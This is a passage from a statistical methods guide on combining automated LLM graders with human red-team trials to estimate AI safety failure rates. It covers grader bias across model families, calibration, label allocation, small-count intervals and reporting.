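| | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In all eight comparisons, the difference estimated with shared calibration was further from the truth than the uncorrected difference. Shared calibration divides the uncorrected difference by J, which enlarges it. This increases the error if the uncorrected difference has the wrong sign or is already too large.

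Biology graded by Mistral Large is the most serious case. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The whole interval is below zero, so a reader would confidently pick the wrong model. The grader accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, and J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler's formula implies a bias of about −46 points in Gemma's estimated accuracy. Shared calibration also put Qwen 14 points too low, which partly offset Gemma's error in the comparison. Gemma 4 also underrated Gemma 3, although both are from the same family.

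Some of the uncorrected differences look very accurate, but only by luck. Mistral Large overrated both models in law by about the same amount, and Gemma 4 underrated both about equally in engineering, so the errors cancelled in each case. A developer who saw only the differences could easily have concluded that these graders were accurate.

The shared calibration interval missed the true difference in six of the eight comparisons, compared with one for the PPI++ interval. Splitting the labels between the models clearly worked better, although PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 10 points.

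The study measured accuracy rather than safety. The two models were right about 70% of the time in maths and biology, so the results don't show how large the errors would be at a failure rate of 5%. Hiding the final answers also made the grader's task unusually hard, and many safety graders have a higher J. But the formula for the bias is algebra, so it applies unchanged to a safety test.

### What the checks miss

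Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models with a confidence interval. A large difference is good reason to reject shared calibration, but Fiedler warns that a small one doesn't justify using it. In maths, both intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration still put Qwen confidently ahead when the models were practically tied. In the worked example of failure, J is 0.75 for both the old and new families, so this check would miss the problem however many labels the evaluator collected. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal it.

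Both of those checks require labels from the new model. Without them, the evaluator can still test whether the grader's corrected score differs significantly from the human rate. In the worked example, the difference between the two should have a standard deviation of √(4.9 + 1), or 2.4 points, so a difference of more than 4.8 points would be significant at the 5% level. The actual difference averages 5 points, and the test detects it only 54% of the time. The human red-teamers would have to run about 340 trials to raise the detection rate to 80%.

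Smaller biases can also do harm, and they are much harder to detect. If τ in the new family matches the evaluator's assumption, the break-even bias, above which combining is a mistake, equals exactly one standard deviation of the difference between the two readings, regardless of the number of human trials. The conflict test detects a bias of that size only about 17% of the time.

In the worked example, combined estimates that pass the test are also just as wrong, on average, as those that fail it, because their error doesn't depend on how far apart the two readings are. The readings agree mostly when the human trials have found too few failures by chance, and then both are too low.

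Another safeguard is to ask how large τ could be, given how few families the evaluator has audited. If the families' average gaps follow a normal distribution and audit noise is small, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their variance is

(K − 1) × estimate / (5th percentile of chi-squared with K − 1 degrees of freedom)

where K is the number of families. For four families this is 3 / 0.352, or about 8.5 times the estimate. An estimated τ of 1 point is then compatible with 2.9 points, and the grader may be worth only 86 human trials instead of 736. The factor is 2.7 for ten families and more than 250 for two.

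K is the number of families here, not models. Auditing ten more models from the same four families would show how much models differ within a family, but it would barely narrow the uncertainty about a new family.

Using the upper bound would have prevented most of the damage in the worked example. With an n₀ of 86, the grader's weight falls to 0.37 and the typical error to 2.3 points, about the same as for the human trials alone. But the bound is reliable only if the new family resembles the others. If a developer trains its models to refuse in a way that earlier models didn't, the old audits can't show how much the grader's bias will change.

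### Auditing each new family

The most reliable fix is to label some transcripts from the new family. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each tested model and, where it matters, for each attack method.

Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a pass-or-fail procedure. The evaluator calibrates the grader on one model, labels about 50 to 200 responses from each new model or configuration, and tests whether the average error of the calibrated score is zero. The evaluator reuses the calibration if the test passes, and otherwise recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score.

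One test of the procedure used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the grader and GPT-5 supplying the reference labels. Three configurations passed, and a deliberately unhelpful one failed by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on average, and the procedure detected this. These results show that the procedure can detect large errors. They are weak evidence that a calibration carries over to other model families, because the model used for calibration and all three that passed were Llama models.

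Fifty labels would also be too few in the worked example. The grader's average bias is 3 points on the known families and −2 points on the new one, where it misses failures in 2% of transcripts and makes no false flags. A test at the 5% level, using the error variance from the known families, would detect the change about a quarter of the time with 50 labels, 60% with 100 and 98% with 200. The test also checks only the average error, so a grader that scores 5 points too low on biology and 5 points too high on cybersecurity would pass if the subjects were equally common. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest checking the error at different score levels as well.

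An evaluator who has collected the labels can use them to correct the grader directly, which is better than using them only for a test. On the new family ρ² is 0.73, so each label used with the grader is as informative as 3.8 labels without it. With 200 random labels, PPI++ would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 1.0 point. This is nearly the precision that the evaluator wrongly claimed at the start using the same grader. It requires 200 labels for the new model, and probably some more for the next model in its family.

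### Adding a family term

An evaluator who audits many models can reduce that cost by estimating how much of the grader's bias each family shares. The simplest version treats the gap for a model as a sum:

gap = overall average + family effect + model effect

The family effects have standard deviation σ_f and the model effects have standard deviation σ_m. For a model from an unaudited family, both effects are unknown, so its error variance is σ_f² + σ_m². Once the evaluator has audited one model from a family, the estimated family effect is a weighted average of that model's gap and the overall average gap (partial pooling). The same rule that set the grader's weight sets these weights.

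Suppose σ_f is 3 points and σ_m is 1. The variance for a new family is 10, and at a failure rate of 8% the grader is as informative as 74 human trials. The evaluator then audits one model from the family with 50 labels and finds a gap 5 points below average, with a standard error of 2 points. The variance in that gap is 14 (9 from the family, 1 from the model and 4 from the audit), so the estimated family effect is 9/14 × −5, or −3.2 points. After subtracting this estimate, the variance for the family's next model is 4.2, and the grader is as informative as 175 human trials. Auditing a second model would raise that to about 250.

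*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a framework that an evaluator could use for this. Its regression predicts each score from the grader (human or automated), the tested model, and an interaction between the two, which measures whether a particular grader is lenient or harsh with a particular model. Another version uses partial pooling, but it groups graders by type and not tested models by family, so the evaluator would have to add the family term. The software for all of the paper's statistical models is open source.

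A Bayesian version also carries the uncertainty about σ_f into the final estimate, whereas the simple n₀ formula treats τ as known. But with only four families, the estimate will depend heavily on the range of σ_f that the evaluator considered plausible beforehand. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework only on simulated data. In their example of a grader favouring its own model, the intervals overlap, and they conclude that firmer evidence would need more data. For a family with no labels, the family term can only widen the interval, though even that would have been a great improvement in the worked example.

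### Recalibrating the grader for many groups at once

Multicalibration corrects the grader's verdicts before the evaluator averages them. The grader attaches a confidence score to each verdict, and an algorithm adjusts these scores until they match the human labels on average within many overlapping groups, such as long replies or replies from one family.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to graders that choose the better of two replies. In its method, CaLLM, the algorithm uses the grader's confidence and a numerical summary of how the replies differ to search for groups with systematic errors. The error linked to the grader's own family fell by a median of about 46%. Telling the algorithm which replies came from that family reduced the error only slightly more, from 5.2% to 4.6% on one dataset, with smaller changes on the others. The grader's accuracy also improved on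 most of the datasets.

The remedy needs far more labels than an audit does. The four datasets with family results contained between 709 and 53,800 labelled comparisons, and the remaining error was largest on the smallest one. The experiments split the data by prompt, so replies from the same families could appear in both the training and test sets. This means the results don't show how the remedy would perform on a new family, and the paper warns that CaLLM may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. A fifth dataset used safety-related prompts but has no family result because it lacked records of which models wrote the replies.

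Multicalibration makes the most sense for a developer that uses one grader constantly and already has thousands of labels from many families. At a 5% failure rate, even 2,000 labels contain only about 100 failures to divide among the groups.

### Limiting the grader's influence

If nobody can label transcripts from the new family, the evaluator can reduce the damage by limiting how far the grader can move the estimate. The evaluator can cap n₀, for example at a third of the number of human trials, or combine the sources only if they pass the conflict test. A third option is to estimate the grader's weight from results on the new model, as Oberst and colleagues do, so that the weight shrinks as the grader and human estimates diverge.

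Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) propose an alternative to the conflict test in *Adapting to Misspecification*. If the grader and human rates differ by less than a chosen threshold, the evaluator uses the ordinary combined estimate. If they differ by more, the evaluator moves the human rate towards the grader's by a fixed amount. This avoids a sudden jump in the estimate when the difference becomes significant. The paper reanalyses a study of newspapers and voter turnout, in which one estimate was unbiased and the other was more precise but possibly biased. Choosing between the two with a significance test gave a mean squared error 75% above that of the unbiased estimate when the bias was moderate. The error of the paper's own methods was 29% to 39% above that of the unbiased estimate when the bias was large, and about 40% below it when there was no bias.

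The table compares these rules in the worked example, with 150 human trials and a true failure rate of 8%. The threshold for the limited pull is one standard deviation of the difference, chosen for illustration, so the grader can move the human rate by at most 2.0 points. The entries are typical errors in percentage points:

| Rule | No family bias | Grader 5 points low | Grader 10 points high |
|---|---|---|---|
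| Human trials alone | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fixed n₀ of 736 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Combine only if the conflict test passes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Limited pull | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Weight estimated from the new model | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| n₀ capped at 50 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The conflict test nearly always catches the 10-point bias but does badly against the 5-point one. The cap does best against the 5-point bias and is the easiest rule to explain. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that the possible error has no limit under any fixed weight, so the cap would also fail against a 20-point bias. An evaluator who can't rule out very large biases should use the cap together with a conflict test.

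None of these rules justifies a narrower interval by itself. The spread of the final estimate depends on the grader's unknown bias, and Armstrong and colleagues show that this bias can't be estimated precisely enough even with large samples. To calculate a valid interval, the evaluator has to assume a limit on the bias. An evaluator with no basis for choosing that limit should report the interval from the human trials.

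The remaining option is to leave the grader out. Replacing it takes fewer human trials than the figure of 736 suggests. With n₀ capped at 50 and no family bias, the grader reduces the typical error from 2.2 to 1.7 points, and about 110 more human trials would achieve the same reduction without any assumption about families. A team that can run those trials, or collect 200 labels on the new model's transcripts, has little reason to rely on audits of other families.

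## Planning the human trials and reporting the result

An evaluator who needs a failure rate to within a given margin can work out beforehand how many human results that takes. For a 95% interval of plus or minus m, the number of independent results is

n* = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / m²

At a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this comes to about 456. A grader worth 53 trials lowers the number to 403, and a label multiplier of 1.5 lowers it to 304. Which of the two saves more depends on the margin:

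| Margin (points) | Human results alone | With a grader worth 53 trials | With a multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 114 | 61 | 76 |
| ±3 | 203 | 150 | 135 |
| ±2 | 456 | 403 | 304 |
| ±1 | 1,825 | 1,772 | 1,217 |

If each tester runs many trials, the evaluator has to multiply these numbers by the design effect. The calculation also needs a guess at θ. If the model turns out to fail 8% of the time, 456 results give a margin of 2.5 points instead of 2.

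For a pass-or-fail decision, the distance between the model's true failure rate and the limit matters more than the margin of error. If the limit is 6% and the true failure rate is 3%, a developer needs about 320 human trials to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the model is under the limit.

### New attacks or more labels

If each human trial takes 12 minutes and each label on an existing transcript takes 2 minutes, the 403 trials take about 81 hours and the 304 labels take about 10 hours.

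Labeling an automated run's transcripts is cheaper, but it only estimates the failure rate under that run's attacks. Labeling more of them won't reveal a trick that the automated attacker never tried. The labels do, however, measure the grader's errors on the model under test, which new trials combined with n₀ do not.

Skilled attackers can also provide much more evidence per attempt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result by how much likelier it is from an acceptable model than from an unsafe one. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with failure rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for a given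 red team. A high attack success rate isn't enough, because an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models can't distinguish between them.

If θ describes automated attacks, the evaluator should spend most of the budget on labels and some on free-form human red-teaming, which is reported separately. If θ describes human attackers, the evaluator has to pay for human trials.

### How many transcripts to label

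*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, by Jane Paik Kim, describes a two-stage design in which the grader scores all N transcripts and people then label n of them. The estimate uses the grader's prediction for every transcript. For each labelled transcript, it also adds the difference (label minus prediction) divided by the probability of labelling that transcript. Because the evaluator sets those probabilities, the estimate stays valid even if the grader predicts the labels badly, though it becomes less precise.

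Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of labels gives

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

where n* is the number needed without a grader and ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's predictions and the labels. In Kim's example n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, so 65 labels are enough if the grader scores 2,000 items. For the example grader, ρ² is 0.335 at a failure rate of 5%. A margin of 2 points then takes 358 labels in a run of 1,000 transcripts, 308 in a run of 10,000, and never fewer than about 304.

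Grading more items helps less when the grader is poor. For a target of 100, Kim finds that doubling the run from 200 to 400 items cuts the labels needed from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1.

The evaluator has to guess ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot. Kim warns that a pilot that overestimates ρ² leads to too few labels, and advises planning with a deliberately low value. If the evaluator plans for 0.335 and the truth is 0.2, the 304 labels give the precision of 380 labels instead of 456. A pilot of 100 random transcripts contains about five failures at this failure rate, so its estimate of ρ² will be very rough.

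### Which transcripts to label

When transcripts are chosen at random, people mostly label ones that provide little new information. In the example run, about 361 of every 400 transcripts are harmless and have already been passed by the grader.

Survey statisticians have a rule for this called Neyman allocation. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020), which applies it to health records among other data, gives the two ingredients: a group should get more labels the larger it is and the more its labels vary. For the example grader at a failure rate of 5%, the calculation is:

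| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run | 8.75% | 91.25% |
| Failures within the group | 45.7% | 1.1% |
| Standard deviation of the labels | 0.498 | 0.104 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.0436 | 0.0950 |
| Best share of the labels | 31% | 69% |

With this split, the variance of the estimate is (0.0436 + 0.0950)² / n. Dividing θ(1 − θ) by the squared sum gives a multiplier of about 2.5, compared with 1.5 for random labels. The exact split matters little, provided that the unflagged transcripts still get a good share:

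| Share of labels on flagged transcripts | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 9% (random sample) | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 31% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.0 |

At 80%, the evaluator would do equally well to ignore the grader and label at random.

The two-fold limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies only when the transcripts to be labeled are chosen at random. The further gain, a factor of about 1.65, doesn't contradict that limit because it comes from labeling more of the transcripts whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

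Written in terms of the grader's error rates, the best multiplier is

1 / [√(sensitivity × (1 − specificity)) + √((1 − sensitivity) × specificity)]²

With the best split, the multiplier doesn't depend on the failure rate. For a model that fails 0.5% of the time, this grader's multiplier stays at 2.5 with the best split but falls to 1.06 with random labels.

That is a large-sample result, and it needs a very large sample when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, only about one unflagged transcript in 950 is a failure, so people would have to label several thousand to measure how many failures the grader misses. The problem remains even at a failure rate of 5%. The formula implies that 185 labels, 127 of them on unflagged transcripts, are enough for a margin of 2 points. But there is about a one in four chance that those 127 contain no failures, which would leave the evaluator with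 no direct estimate of how many the grader missed.

The split also depends on the evaluator's estimates of the grader's error rates, which may be wrong. If the grader's sensitivity is actually 0.50, putting 31% of the labels on flagged transcripts still gives a multiplier of 1.3, slightly better than random labelling. If the sensitivity is 0.20, the multiplier is 0.9, and the evaluator would have done better without the grader.

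Graders that give a numerical score allow more than two groups. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) simulated an audit in which 5.9% of online comments broke the rules. Grouping the comments by classifier score required many fewer labels than random sampling, and dividing the labels among the groups based on a small pilot worked better than dividing them equally.

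Newer results are more mixed. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used data sets fully labelled by people, so they could replay different sampling plans and compare each estimate with the true value. On three human-preference data sets, random sampling without score groups had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than labelling the same fraction of each of ten score groups. With the groups, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

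The labeling plan then used the grader's own confidence to decide which groups needed more labels. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the plan cut one group from 25 labels to 5 because the grader had scored its answers close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score groups and labelling the same fraction of each. This is sound advice if nobody has audited the grader. But none of their tasks was a safety test with rare failures, and an evaluator with audits of similar models has good reason to oversample the flagged transcripts. Using a quarter to a third of the labels on flagged transcripts captures most of the gain from oversampling and leaves the rest for the unflagged transcripts, where the misses are.

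The evaluator should decide how to split the human labels among groups before labelling starts. If a pilot determines the split and its labels also count towards the final average, the estimate can be biased. A group whose few pilot labels happen to be identical appears to have little variation, so it gets few additional labels, and the unrepresentative pilot labels dominate its average. Liu and colleagues found that this caused biases of up to 1.83 percentage points, and that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

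### Active labelling and confident mistakes

Active labelling makes the choice transcript by transcript. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between cheap grades and expensive labels. If everyone labels at one fixed rate, the best rate is

√[(cost of a grade / cost of a label) × D / (V − D)]

where V is θ(1 − θ) and D is the average squared gap between the grader's score and the human label. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is the share of transcripts that the grader gets wrong. If D is close to V or above it, the evaluator should label everything and drop the grader.

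The example grader fails this test because its D is 5.75% and V is only 4.75%. D is this high because the method counts each flag as a certain failure, as plain PPI does. Replacing each verdict with the failure rate in its group, 46% for flagged transcripts and 1% for unflagged ones, lowers D to 3.2%. If a grade costs a thousandth as much as a label, people should then label about 4.5% of the transcripts.

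In the active version, each transcript's probability of being labeled is proportional to the grader's expected error on it, up to a maximum of 1. With only two groups, this is Neyman allocation again, and people label a flagged transcript about 4.8 times as often as an unflagged one. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) points out that the evaluator doesn't know the expected errors and has to estimate them.

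In a test on Chatbot Arena comparisons, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using expensive labels alone. They set the labelling rates using comparisons between other models, and the expensive labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not people. On a question-answering task with human labels, active labelling was only slightly better than a fixed rate. Knowing the grader's true errors would have helped far more, so the weak point was the grader's estimate of its own uncertainty.

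A confidently wrong grader can make active labelling worse than random labelling. Suppose a run of 10,000 transcripts contains 100 failures that the grader is almost certain are harmless, and people label 400 transcripts:

- At a uniform rate of 4%, people find about four of the 100. Each counts as 25 transcripts, and this group adds a standard error of about 0.5 points.
- If the grader's confidence lowers the rate for this group to 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that people find none, and the estimate is then a full point too low on average. Each one they do find counts as 200 transcripts and raises the estimate by 2 points. The standard error from this group is about 1.4 points.

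The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator runs the test only once. In most runs, the data would contain no sign that the grader had missed anything.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reduces this risk by moving the labelling rates towards a uniform rate when the grader's uncertainty estimates look unreliable. With GPT-4o as the grader on tasks such as detecting political bias, the method was almost never worse than uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues adapted it to their question-answering data, where it beat its own uniform version on 18 of the 19 systems but beat equal-rate labelling within ten score groups on only four. It also went over the label budget in about half the runs. For most safety tests, a fixed split of labels between a few score groups is probably better, with a minimum number in the group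 the grader is surest about.

### When people find no failures

If a model's failure rate is θ, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
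| 10,000 | 0.03% |

(This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, which is why 100 clean transcripts gave 3.6% earlier.)

Kaur shows that a test with no failures does little to distinguish between very low failure rates. If 520 prompts produce no failures, that result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and most dangerous failures, developers need evidence other than larger benchmarks.

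These bounds assume correct labels. If the zero comes from a grader, the bound is about 3/(n × sensitivity).

A prior based on the grader's score lowers the upper bound on the failure rate without any new evidence from people. Suppose 200 human trials find no failures, which gives an upper bound of 1.5%. The grader's corrected score is 0.2%, and the evaluator counts it as 500 pseudo-trials with one failure. The combined Beta distribution has an upper bound of 0.43%. The prior alone would have given 0.60%, so most of the apparent precision comes from assuming that the grader's score is typically within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate on a model nobody has audited.

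Reducing n₀, which is normally the cautious choice, makes this worse. With 50 pseudo-trials, the same score of 0.2% counts as a tenth of a failure. This prior puts most of its probability very close to zero, so the upper bound falls to 0.23%. An evaluator can avoid this by always entering at least one pseudo-failure, which gives a bound of 1.2% with 50 pseudo-trials. Either way, the report should give the 1.5% from the human trials next to the combined figure.

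### Intervals for small counts

The textbook (Wald) interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when failures are few, because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead calculates the standard error from each candidate failure rate, and includes the candidates that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a failure rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

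*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, provides real counts to compare them on. People rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, including 3 among the 90 from Claude. The paper reports exact intervals. The table adds the other two methods, a case with no failures, and how often each interval would contain a true failure rate of 1% after 100 trials:

| Method | 13 in 360 | 3 in 90 | 0 in 200 | Contains a true rate of 1% |
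|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.7% to 5.5% | −0.4% to 7.0% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 6.1% | 1.1% to 9.3% | 0% to 1.9% | 92% |
| Exact | 1.9% to 6.1% | 0.7% to 9.4% | 0% to 1.8% | 98% |

The Wald interval does badly in the last column because 37% of those samples contain no failures, which gives the interval zero width. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has the same flaw because resampling 200 non-failures produces only non-failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against the bootstrap for small evaluations in general. The exact interval is the safest choice for a release decision because its coverage never falls below 95%. The Wilson interval is somewhat narrower on average and is reasonable for routine monitoring.

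*PresenceBench* also reports a comparison of small counts well. One version of the system failed 6 of 72 cases and the other failed 1 of 72, a difference of 6.9 percentage points with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. *PresenceBench* gives the counts without claiming that either version is safer.

Estimates that combine several groups of transcripts have no equally simple exact interval. In the earlier audit, with 200 labels on flagged transcripts and 200 on unflagged ones, the usual formula gives an interval of about 3.5% to 6.3%. Using the exact interval for the unflagged group, where people found only two failures, raises the upper end to 7.2% before allowing for any error in the flagged group. Liu and colleagues found that, with 100 labels spread over ten groups, nominal 95% intervals for one system contained the true value only 86% of the time. They suggest merging groups that have very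 few labels, or adding labels to those groups, and then checking the coverage again.

### What a report should contain

Readers can check a combined estimate only if the report gives its components separately. Fiedler recommends stating the quantity being estimated, the correction used, which models the calibration labels came from, and which sources of error the interval covers. The report should also give the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals. If those numbers look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better result.

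A safety estimate that uses earlier audits needs a few more entries. Here is what the report could look like for the model from the unfamiliar family, which fails 8% of the time. The human red-teamers have found 12 failures in 150 trials:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Human result | 12 of 150 trials, 8.0% |
| Human-only 95% interval (exact) | 4.2% to 13.6% |
| Raw flag rate | 600 of 10,000 transcripts, 6.0% |
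| Grader's errors on this model | Not measured |
| Grader's errors on four other families | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 |
| Correction | Subtract 3 points |
| n₀ and grader's weight | 736 trials, 0.83 |
| Combined estimate and 95% interval | 3.8%, 2.1% to 5.6% |
| Combined estimate if the corrected score is 5 points too low | 8.0% |

The report should also include the attack definition, the number of testers and the rule for settling disputed labels. If people have labelled this model's own transcripts, the label multiplier replaces n₀, and the report should describe how they chose the transcripts.

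The table shows that the combined estimate is less than half the human one and that nobody has measured the grader's errors on this model. Readers given only the combined line would see a precise 3.8% without knowing either of these things.

The last entry shows the effect of a larger family bias. The evaluator calculates it by adding the grader's weight times the assumed bias, here 0.83 × 5, to the combined estimate. It is also useful to report the smallest bias that would change the decision. If the release limit is 6%, a bias of 2.6 points would move the estimate above it, and a bias of about half a point would move the upper end of the interval above it.

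### When the weight decides the release

The evaluator's choice of n₀ can settle whether this model passes. The human result is 8%, the grader's corrected score is 3%, and the limit is 6%:

| Basis for n₀ | n₀ | Grader's weight | Estimate | Under the 6% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trials alone | 0 | 0 | 8.0% | No |
| Cap at a third of the human trials | 50 | 0.25 | 6.8% | No |
| Upper bound on τ from four families | 86 | 0.36 | 6.2% | No |
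| Estimated τ of 1 point | 736 | 0.83 | 3.8% | Yes |

Every row uses the same trials and the same transcripts. If the human rate is above the limit and the grader's score is below it, the result changes at

n₀ = n × (human rate − limit) / (limit − grader's score)

which here is 150 × 2 / 3, or 100 trials. That corresponds to a τ of about 2.7 points. The four audited families gave an estimate of 1 point and an upper bound of 2.9, so they can't show which side of the line the model is on.

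The evaluator should therefore write down n₀ and the decision rule before seeing the human results. A good rule is to pass the model only if it stays under the limit at every value of n₀ that the audits allow. A rule based only on the upper end of the interval doesn't solve the problem, because a larger n₀ both moves the estimate towards the grader's score and narrows the interval.

If the decision depends on n₀, the developer needs more evidence about this model. The grader makes no false flags on this family, which raises its label multiplier from 1.5 to about 3.8. With labels on 200 randomly chosen transcripts from the model, a typical 95% interval would therefore run from about 6% to 10%, and the estimate wouldn't use n₀.
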